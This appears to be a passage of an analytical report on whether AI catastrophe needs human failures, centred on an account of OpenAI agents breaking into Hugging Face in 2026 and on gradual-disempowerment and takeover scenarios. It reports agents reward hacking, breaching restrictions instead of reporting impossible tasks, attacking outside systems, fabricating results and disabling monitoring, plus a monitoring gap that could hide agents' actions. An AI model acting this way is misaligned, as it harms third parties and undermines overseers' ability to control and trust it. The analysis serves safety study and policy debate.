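The earlier lapses look like the chain that the stacked-failure view requires, but they may have had a common cause. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour didn't always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it could take expertise from several teams. If nobody was responsible for noticing that agents had started to cooperate, that single gap could explain why staff underreacted in May, June and early July.

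### Why both readings can be true

The break-in probably wouldn't have happened without both the models' misalignment and OpenAI's lapses. The misalignment explains why hundreds of agents tried to get round the rules, and the lapses explain how they reached another company's systems. A well-behaved model would have reported that its task was impossible, even in a poorly isolated test, and proper isolation would have limited a badly behaved model to producing alarming transcripts. Experts who spoke to TIME in July saw both problems, and thought the incident had exposed major gaps in safety, security, monitoring and alignment (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

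People also helped create the misalignment. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one case, an agent copied the program it was supposed to recreate, earned a reward, and so became more likely to cheat again.

The July test had a similar flaw, according to Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. As Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* relays from Fortune, an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or the scorer caught it cheating. If p is the chance that cheating goes undetected, and a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the expected score from cheating is

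p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

An agent that fails honestly scores 0, so cheating raises its expected score whenever there is any chance it won't be caught. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

Somebody chose that scoring system, but the choice may have been no worse than common practice. OpenAI says that all current leading language models engage in reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend. If so, even competent developers have the problem of models that are inclined to cheat. But OpenAI could have decided differently about restarting the test on 7 July, given what it already knew.

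Nguyen and colleagues go further and call model outputs simply the result of human processes and decisions. In one sense that is true of any machine, but it would make every AI accident a human failure, as the coordination standard nearly does. Their claim that there is no evidence the agents were uncontrollable is more useful. OpenAI stopped the tests once it decided to, but its early July repairs failed almost at once, so fixing known weaknesses and continuing was not enough to control these agents.

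OpenAI probably fell below common practice at least once, so the break-in isn't the counterexample that the hard-problem position needs. But one accident with several lapses doesn't prove the stacked-failure view either.

### A hacking test and ordinary use

The break-in is also weak evidence about ordinary deployment, because few customers would run anything like OpenAI's experiments. OpenAI was asking the models to hack, with safeguards off and far more time to reason than some of its products allow, and it ran tens of thousands of agents.

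The missing safeguards probably made a large difference. After the break-in, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products. These additions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. In another experiment, a second model reviewed the agents' riskier actions and would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI checked.

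These results are preliminary and come from a company with an interest in them. A hundredfold reduction might still leave some risk with this many agents, because a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face and hundreds of others then copied it. OpenAI only recommends the second-model review to its customers, so an operator can skip it.

A less dramatic event on 8 May may be more relevant to everyday use. During training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to several online documents. It couldn't open them because OpenAI had blocked its access to the internet. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but instead of reporting the problem, it tried to break through the restriction, and failed. Office workers often give AI agents spreadsheets with broken links, though this agent lacked the protections of a finished product.

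OpenAI's later disclosures also concern more ordinary work. In early October it reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An agent that can switch off its own monitoring weakens a barrier that both developers and operators rely on, even if it never uses that ability to do harm.

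The damage at Hugging Face fell far short of harm to 800 million people. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect the company's other models, applications or software packages.

### Was OpenAI unusually careless?

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying California had singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This defence is relevant under the common-practice standard, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier description of the incident as rare and unexpected.

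Agents have misbehaved elsewhere. METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents went against their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By mid-October, Fortune had counted more than 100 cases of agents from leading laboratories escaping their limits and attacking outside organisations' systems, including US government agencies' websites.

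According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted more than 80 incidents to investigators and had made 27 of them public. This count and Fortune's total probably use different definitions, and a company under investigation may have to reveal incidents that its competitors can keep private, so the two figures don't establish that OpenAI was responsible for most of the incidents.

Something similar happened even at the UK's AI Security Institute, which is devoted to AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* describes a test in which a model tried to break into the institute's own systems to find answers to an impossible benchmark. The institute has no product to sell, so commercial haste can't explain the attempt. Anthropic's models also caused cybersecurity incidents that the company's earlier tests had not predicted.

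These cases suggest that models from several developers will attack the systems around them when a task is too hard. They don't show that staff elsewhere have made the same mistakes as OpenAI's, who saw agents escape, let a test continue, and restarted it two days after discovering a serious compromise. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model behind most of the attack.

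Other companies haven't published similar timelines, so any comparison with OpenAI is tentative. OpenAI's difficulty in training models not to cheat looks normal, but its decision to restart the test looks worse than normal. The normal level of care may also be too low. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. If competitors would also have restarted the test after two days, OpenAI's decision would meet the common-practice standard without making Hugging Face any safer.

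## Can ordinary use of AI add up to a catastrophe?

On the accumulation position, a catastrophe could happen even if AI systems mostly did what their owners wanted, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had asked to do so. Millions of people and organisations would hand work over to AI because it was cheaper or better, and the combined effect would cause the harm. This position is the most direct challenge to the stacked-failure view because an investigator could examine each decision and find nothing wrong with it.

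### From one bank to all of them

Suppose a bank lets an AI system decide which small businesses get loans. The system answers in seconds and loses less money than the bank's loan officers did. Other banks have to follow or lose customers. Fewer young people train as loan officers, and those who remain have little bargaining power because the bank can manage without them. After some years, suppliers and tax offices expect answers in seconds too, and their own AI systems deal directly with the bank's. A bank that wanted people to make the decisions again would find few trained loan officers to hire, and it would be slower than everyone it dealt with.

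In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI to replace human workers across the whole economy. They note that copying an AI system takes only computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employing people also means following rules on wages, safety and social security that have few equivalents for AI. And people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over, so expertise can start to disappear before the machines are ready.

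The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the last step in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He argued that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get it done, and the system they have built could stop them from turning back. Counting the AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose turning back.

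In the early steps, firms adopt AI much as they have adopted most useful technologies. The argument differs from history in that displaced workers are expected to have nowhere to go. A calculator did arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could do both. If it can't, people can probably move to the work that remains, as they have before, and they will keep most of their bargaining power.

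### A hundred sensible firms

Sensible choices can make everybody worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 firms decides whether to delegate its work to AI. A firm that delegates gains 1 a year and causes harm of 5 a year, spread evenly across all 100 firms.

The firm's own share of the harm it causes is 5/100, or 0.05. Delegating therefore leaves it better off by

1 − 0.05 = 0.95,

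whatever the other firms do. If k firms delegate, each of them ends the year with 1 − 0.05k, and each firm that holds out ends it with −0.05k. Holding out never pays. When all 100 delegate, each firm ends up with

1 − (100 × 0.05) = −4.

As long as fewer than 20 firms delegate, those that do are better off than they were before. The early evidence therefore looks good to anyone who studies only the firms that have adopted AI.

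More generally, let g be a firm's gain from delegating, h the total harm its delegating causes, and n the number of firms that share that harm equally. Delegating pays for each firm if g is greater than h/n, but if they all delegate, they are all worse off when h is greater than g. With a gain of 1 and 100 firms, both conditions hold for any harm between 1 and 100. With fewer firms, the range is narrower. If four equal owners held all 100 firms, each owner would bear a quarter of the harm, so delegating would no longer pay if the harm were above 4.

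An agreement not to delegate would save every firm 4 a year, but each firm could still gain 0.95 by breaking it. A tax of 1 on each firm that delegates would work better, if someone could collect it.

So far, nothing in the example is permanent. Suppose that going back to human staff costs each firm 2 at first, and the cost doubles every year as experienced people retire. After five years the cost is 64, which each firm would need 16 years of savings to recover even if all the firms went back together. A firm that went back alone would pay the 64 and then be 0.95 a year worse off.

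The example shows that the accumulation argument is coherent, but it assumes the most important point, that the harm is greater than the gain. If each delegation caused harm of only 0.5, every firm would end up with +0.5 and none would want to go back. Most technologies have presumably been more like that.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

Products that people used exactly as intended have caused serious harm before, even though no single user made a noticeable difference. From the 1920s, oil companies added a lead compound to petrol to make engines run smoothly, and the exhaust spread lead, which damages children's brains. Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable, didn't burn and weren't poisonous to the people using them. The gases drifted into the upper atmosphere and destroyed ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet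 light.

The two cases differ in how much anyone was at fault. Lead was a well-known poison, and public-health experts objected to leaded petrol in the 1920s. The chemists who introduced CFCs had little reason to suspect a danger that scientists identified only in 1974. CFCs are therefore the better example of harm that occurred without anyone failing the common-practice standard, at least until 1974.

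Both cases also support the sceptics' view, because laws and treaties eventually curbed the harm. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on CFCs in 1987, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, about a century after the first sales.

Delegation to AI might be harder to undo than the use of CFCs. Chemists could replace CFCs with other gases, and most people's jobs didn't change. Replacing AI that had taken over a large part of the world's work would mean finding and training a workforce. Governments might also depend on AI to write and enforce a law restricting it, a problem they didn't have with CFCs.

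### Five versions of the argument

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is one of the best-known accounts of a gradual catastrophe. It describes, in two parts, how things could go wrong under something like business as usual, without a war, a sudden jump in AI's abilities or people "asleep at the wheel".

In one part, AI becomes very good at producing whatever people can measure, and the measurements stop matching what people want. A company might train a system to bring about results that look good to people on video. Christiano thinks such a system could well avoid killing anyone. But the videos would still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, and people would miss the problem because the facts that reveal it would be too complicated for them to understand.

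*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses academic citation scores to illustrate the same problem. A researcher could raise their score by publishing papers with errors, because other researchers would cite those papers when correcting them. A government could also raise national income with factories that polluted so heavily that people were worse off.

In the other part of Christiano's account, AI systems that seek influence tend to gain more of it, so they will spread unless developers find and remove them. This scenario is closer to the hard-problem position than to accumulation, and it can end with AI systems in control of armies. Christiano was describing what happens if people fail to make AI systems reliably try to do what their users want. He thought people would probably succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe.

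Andrew Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. One is about the Production Web, a network of automated companies that come to trade mostly with each other. A "robust agent-agnostic process" would continue much the same with different participants. In the Production Web story, that process is competition to produce, so replacing a reckless manager with a careful one would change little.

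The Production Web has a gap, however. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also join the web, and it isn't obvious when that company would start to act against its shareholders, who need air and water. The example of the 100 firms suggests why it might pollute, since its shareholders would receive all of its profits but bear only a small part of the damage to the air. But that doesn't explain why the same shareholders, as voters, would let pollution continue until it killed them.

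Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they have always needed people. Workers earn wages, so companies make what workers want to buy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even a destructive ideology needs living believers, which has limited how much harm it could do. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue, staffs the police and spreads the ideas, these incentives and limits all weaken together.

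The best evidence Kulveit and colleagues offer comes from *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxes. These governments tend to be less answerable to the public, and they can use the money to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The pattern is real, but rentier states still need people as soldiers and officials, so they show only part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

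Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are now but have less and less say in what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get food, land or energy in an economy that looks wealthy. A relatively disempowered population might never suffer a catastrophe, if that means harm to hundreds of millions of people. But if it could never regain control, Kulveit and colleagues would call the loss an existential catastrophe even if everyone were comfortable, because humanity would have lost the ability to choose its own future.

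In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposed the accumulative risk hypothesis, in which smaller harms weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. In her hypothetical 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and faked video has made public debate almost impossible. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

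Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, reaches a similar conclusion in three steps. AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms make one another worse, and the total is large enough for an existential catastrophe. He explains the second step more specifically than Kasirzadeh does. Inequality can lead to unrest, constant emergencies exhaust institutions, and disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Rich people can protect themselves from much of the harm, for example by using private hospitals, so the people with the most power to act have less reason to do so.

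Bales says he is describing failures that are plausible enough to prepare for, rather than the most probable future. He compares this to how NASA plans for a space mission. He also deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI could help, such as better defences against hackers, so his paper can't show that the harms would outweigh the benefits.

The five versions end differently and become irreversible at different points. Neither Bales nor Kulveit and colleagues say exactly when theirs becomes irreversible, so their entries in the last column are partly interpretation.

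| Version | Where it ends | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | People can't steer society, and AI systems may control the armed forces | When events get out of human control, perhaps about a year before any open takeover |
| Critch | Extinction, as automated companies use up what people need to live | When people depend on the companies too heavily to switch them off |
| Kasirzadeh | A collapse from which civilisation never recovers | At the event that triggers the collapse |
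| Bales | Extreme concentration of power, loss of control to many AI systems, or an AI takeover | When people can no longer undo the new arrangement |
| Kulveit and colleagues | People permanently lose influence, and perhaps the means to survive | When economies, states and cultures no longer need people |

Only some of these scenarios involve ordinary deployment alone. Kasirzadeh's collapse begins with a deliberate attack, and her description of 2040 also includes terrorists who use AI to design pathogens. Bales includes cyberattacks and biological weapons among his harms. A defender of the stacked-failure view could fairly say that Kasirzadeh's and Bales's scenarios contain plenty of human wrongdoing. The Production Web, gradual disempowerment, and the part of Christiano's account about measurement don't require any wrongdoing.

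In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that AI no more capable than today's could raise the risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war, without causing one itself. For example, fear of losing an AI race could make rival states less willing to cooperate. This claim is easier to believe than any of the five scenarios, but it gives less support to the ordinary-deployment view because somebody would still have to start the war.

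### How far has it gone?

So far, economic data show little sign of disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and that consumer spending is fairly stable at around 70%. If AI were already replacing people on the scale they describe, the labour share should be falling steeply. The survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cited found that workers used generative AI for at most 3.5% of working hours in August 2024. Use has grown since, but it would have to grow enormously before employers could do without most people.

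Steady or rising wages wouldn't settle the question, though. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow while AI takes over some tasks and makes people more productive at the rest, and collapse only shortly before full automation. The model may be wrong, but if it is right, wages would be a poor warning, because workers would be doing unusually well just before they lost their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other things, such as how many major company decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised.

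Routine use of AI has already caused harm. Starbucks' scheduling software and Chicago's gunshot-detection microphones both worked as intended and made some people's lives worse. But one company or police force could shut down each system, so the harm is far from catastrophic.

There is also evidence that similar faults can appear in competing products. Users published their conversations with Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot, and later models were trained on the text. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting can make Llama 3.1 405B, a model from a different company, behave like Sydney. They say the harm so far is small. A more serious fault, such as a shared error in judging loans or harvests, could spread in the same way.

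When models share an error, people may take it for confirmation. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that if AI agents are too alike, a failure that affects all of them looks just like genuine agreement. Suppose three AI systems each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and all three agree, the chance that they are wrong is

0.1³ / (0.1³ + 0.9³) ≈ 0.14%.

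If they always make the same errors, the chance is still 10%, about 70 times as high. Someone who sees only the three matching answers can't tell which case applies. This makes an accident like the grain famine more likely, but it doesn't by itself show that people are losing control of society.

An incident in Australia is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. In February 2021 the government proposed making Facebook and Google pay for the news they carried. As Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen recount, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The companies could put pressure on the government because its citizens relied on their services. But the two sides reached an agreement, so the incident is evidence of bargaining power, not of lost control.

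Many academics share the concern about accumulation. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and concluded that risks to whole societies rarely have a single source and tend to build up over time. But they recorded what academics had written without judging whether it was plausible. Kasirzadeh co-wrote the review, so it isn't fully independent support for her hypothesis.

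### Could people undo the damage?

In a comment on Christiano's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a long, slow decline is unlikely. If people have fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to build better AI and to reverse problems such as manipulative social media. If they have lost the power to reverse such problems, they would soon lose nearly all control over the future. On this view, the gradual accumulation of harm is at most a short stage before either recovery or an AI takeover.

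Christiano partly agreed about the timing. He expected a takeover to follow soon after people lost the ability to steer society, perhaps within about a year. But he thought the slower stage mattered more, because it included the last chances to prevent the outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues disagree with Shulman's more hopeful possibility. They think society could drift away from what people want even while each AI system does what its users ask. In the example of the 100 firms, a perfectly loyal AI adviser would tell each firm to delegate, because delegating leaves that firm 0.95 better off. Loyal advisers solve the problem only if they also help the firms make an agreement that everyone keeps.

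AI systems might be good at coordination. Another commenter, Wei Dai, expected them to avoid many of the difficulties people have with it. He listed this as an additional danger, since a country that let its AI-run companies merge could end up with one system controlling its whole economy. But the same ability could help companies or governments check that their rivals were keeping a promise. Whether aligned AI makes accumulation less likely therefore depends largely on whether people use it to cooperate or only to compete.

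One objection, mainly to Kasirzadeh's argument, is that civilisations have collapsed before, but humanity survived and built new ones. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent.

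*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, points out that gradual scenarios all assume that technology keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh. In her scenario, by 2040 the world has split into rival trading blocs and companies face constant economic warfare, which would make it hard to keep building chips and data centres. AI might stop spreading before society became fragile enough to collapse. Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment scenario can avoid this difficulty because its economy keeps growing.

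### Would people notice?

People who would surely notice losing their jobs might not notice losing influence, especially if they were getting richer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that still has elections and elected politicians, but where AI systems advise on which laws to pass, write them and carry them out. Its crime rate is low and its public services work well. Campaigning against such a government would be hard, partly because anyone checking its decisions might need AI to understand them.

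Even if people did notice, they might not be able to act. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI would have similar reasons to resist restrictions, and more money to do it with. Bales adds that a group that gave up AI on its own would lose out to groups that kept using it.

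These replies give stronger reasons to doubt that people would act than to doubt that they would notice the problem. Researchers have published detailed descriptions of gradual disempowerment while most work still depends on people, so at least some people have noticed very early. The tobacco case supports both sides, since many governments did eventually restrict smoking.

Bales considers a related doubt. Governments already pursue imperfect targets such as national income, companies already serve narrow interests, and civilisation has survived. He answers that AI could make this worse by concentrating power in fewer hands, weakening the influence of human preferences and causing harm on a larger scale. He adds that a world run by AI would be unprecedented, so experience of today's world is a less reliable guide. That last reason justifies less confidence about the outcome, but it doesn't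 show that it would be bad.

### Would markets still serve people?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people are good customers mainly because they earn wages. An automated economy might therefore not keep producing food, houses and holidays for them, even though companies need customers and most final customers are now people.

Suppose the economy becomes ten times larger while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 6%. Total wages stay the same, because 6% of ten is 60% of one. Workers could buy as many manufactured goods as before, and probably more, since automation should make those goods cheaper. But they would compete for land and energy with whoever received the other 94%. If the price of land rose tenfold, workers on the same wages would struggle to pay rent.

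At first, the other 94% would go mostly to people who own companies and shares. The market would still serve human customers, but much richer ones. The economy would stop serving people only if AI systems controlled the spending. Kulveit and colleagues think that might happen because people couldn't supervise so many fast decisions, or because some AI systems would in effect own themselves. This is one of the less certain parts of their argument, since legislatures could refuse to let AI systems own property and owners have a strong reason to watch their money.

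Governments could also tax the owners and pay everyone an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a gradual loss of control in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive. It similarly concludes that much of the remedy lies in managing how society adopts AI and in meeting people's needs, which a developer can't do by testing its product.

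Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens who needed such payments to live would have little power over a government that didn't need their work or taxes. This is a serious worry, but pensioners already live largely on government payments and still have considerable political influence, because they vote. Their influence might not survive if the government no longer needed any of its citizens, and no country has yet been in that position.

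### Is a failure to coordinate a human failure?

If all 100 firms end up at −4 when they could have agreed to stay at zero, they have failed by the coordination standard. But each firm did what a competent firm would do, so none of them failed by the common-practice standard.

The objection is stronger when applied to governments. They now routinely restrict products that cause widespread harm, partly because of what they learned from leaded petrol and CFCs. A government that knew each delegation caused five times as much harm as benefit, and did nothing, might fall below normal government practice. The catastrophe would then involve a human failure, even if every firm had met the normal standard for firms.

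But the government would first have to know the size of the harm, and the early evidence would make delegation look profitable. It could also face the same choice as the firms. If the 100 players are countries, a country that taxes AI on its own gives up the gain and still suffers the harm caused by the other 99. The Montreal Protocol shows that countries can act together when they agree on the danger and have substitutes available. Kulveit and colleagues write that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" to stop gradual disempowerment. If they are right, it is hard to say what a competent government would have done differently.

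## Do warnings lead to correction in time?

The stacked-failure view depends on people learning from visible harm. If they find and fix the cause of each accident, a catastrophe can happen only after they have mishandled several warnings. The ordinary-deployment view depends on correction failing or coming too late even when people respond with normal competence. AI developers had many warnings in 2026, so their responses are some evidence about which expectation is more realistic.

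People can correct a dangerous course only if five conditions hold:

- somebody can see the harm;
- people agree on its cause well enough to know what to change;
- someone has the authority to stop;
- whoever has that authority can afford to use it;
- the damage isn't yet permanent.

### How much time a warning gives

Suppose the worst harm that a single AI failure can do doubles every d months. Let W be the harm from the first failure that people notice, and C the harm from which society can't recover. The time between the warning and the catastrophe is then

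d × log₂(C / W).

If d is four months, people have about 40 months to respond when the first warning is a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe, and 12 months when it is an eighth as bad. If an AI system behaves well until nobody can stop it, W equals C and they have no time. These numbers are invented, and real harm wouldn't grow so smoothly, but a mild first accident helps only if people use the time it gives them.

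Some people took the limited damage at Hugging Face as a reason to worry less. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* rejects this inference in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen. It compares the break-in to a mild cough that is the first symptom of cancer, which is alarming because the patient already knows that cancer gets worse. Similarly, the post argues, the break-in settled whether AI agents would attack a company unprompted, and people already knew how harmful hacking can be.

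### What the developers stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or stopped part of their work at least four times between July and November 2026.

| What prompted it | What the company held back | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face break-in in July | OpenAI stopped one stage of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and postponed its largest planned run | OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August |
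| OpenAI's tests of Astra, announced on 7 August | OpenAI slowed development and paused internal work that fell short of its security requirements | OpenAI released Astra on 3 September |
| A research model's access to the internet on 20 September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| No particular incident | Anthropic moved the start of its next model's training from November to January | Still in force on 1 December |

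OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its leading model, in late September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

The best evidence for the sceptics is probably OpenAI's response to the Astra tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company acted because it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had "critical" hacking abilities. It did so before Astra had caused an accident. Anthropic's delay in training its latest model didn't follow an accident either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, the company's head, said he wanted to meet a higher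 standard of safety.

The September pause is more awkward for them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described new controls to keep risky work off the internet. About a month later, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI says it contained this incident, whereas it had learned of the July attack from the victim, so it may have become better at responding to escapes than at preventing them.

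The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the September pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to escape from its research systems, and some of them reached the internet. The company repaired the weaknesses they had found and restarted training. It said that none of the routes would have let agents reach the internet easily while hiding their activity from its monitors.

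The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the repairs.

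A correction can stall without anyone being obviously careless, as happened with a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's programmers fixed the flaw in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time. Most users therefore didn't benefit from the fix until OpenAI's agents found the flaw months later and the company reported it.

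### Warnings that stay inside a company

Outsiders can't respond to an accident they haven't heard about. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an article from the American think tank CNAS, cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research on this point. Companies feel more pressure to disclose an incident that harms someone else than one confined to their own systems.

Even harm to others can take months to become public. Google reported on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. If Google knew in May and had said so then, OpenAI could have learned from the accident two months before its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

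The Hugging Face case brought other incidents to light, which suggests that one conspicuous accident can make companies look for, or at least admit to, others. OpenAI began a wide review of what its models had been doing, and by late October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Anthropic reported that it had examined 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case the following week.

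CNAS wants to make incident reports compulsory, including for models used only inside a company. It cites the AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 25 June that would require companies to disclose significant incidents. Such a law would help with accidents like Google's but would do little about harm that accumulates, because a bank whose loan software works as intended has no incident to report.

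### What people think went wrong

People may draw different lessons from an accident that everybody can see. Hugging Face, whose business benefits when people use open-weight models, stressed that it had turned to a Chinese open-weight model after the leading closed models refused to help. Its chief executive shared commentary that portrayed the Chinese model as a heroic defender. Astral Codex Ten points out that the attack had already succeeded when Hugging Face turned to the model, which analysed the records afterwards without identifying the attacker.

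A deeper disagreement is over whether good practice is enough. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but complains that Amodei asserts the rest of his case more than he argues for it.

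Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is more pessimistic. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a company could fix every lapse its accidents revealed and still be unable to build such a system safely. The accidents of 2026 don't show whether he is right, because better practice would have prevented or limited many of them and none involved a superintelligence.

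But people can act before they agree. After July, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring, security and alignment training at the same time, without first deciding which had mattered most.

### Who can order a stop

In practice, the company that builds a model decides whether to stop. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's leaders can accept or reject the advice. A board committee oversees these decisions. The arrangement worked for GPT-6.1 Astra, at least in that researchers objected and the company listened. But the leaders who can overrule the safety group also have to keep up with competitors.

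Governments had much less authority. CNAS noted in July that the US government had no oversight of the capabilities of companies' internal models. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal. The main US government centre for testing advanced AI had about $10 million a year, compared with about $88 million for Britain's AI Security Institute. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for internal controls and outside auditors.

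The accord has had some effect. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented this as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of a promise Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, made in September to match Anthropic, which was offering evaluators the access an employee would have. One assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

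That is much more than the three investigators had in their six days at OpenAI in the summer. It lets outsiders report a danger but still doesn't let them stop the work.

Amodei wants the law to go further and let the government stop a company from releasing a model, or from training or using it internally, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Passing such a law could take a long time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

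### What a pause costs

OpenAI reported that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the company also said its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a laboratory that slows down alone can't tell whether others are slowing down too.

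Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay. The company had gone public on 19 November, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. But a stock index change may explain part of the rise. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, notes that a stock index company was adding Anthropic's shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Tech Trenches also complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knows when it had planned to start and decides when it is ready. The blog accepts that there probably was a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in its prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Anthropic kept releasing new products in the meantime.

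Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous AI abilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right. The delay might matter a good deal to Anthropic's market position but hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives, because the company's research continues in the meantime. That small effect may be the reason a company can accept this kind of pause.

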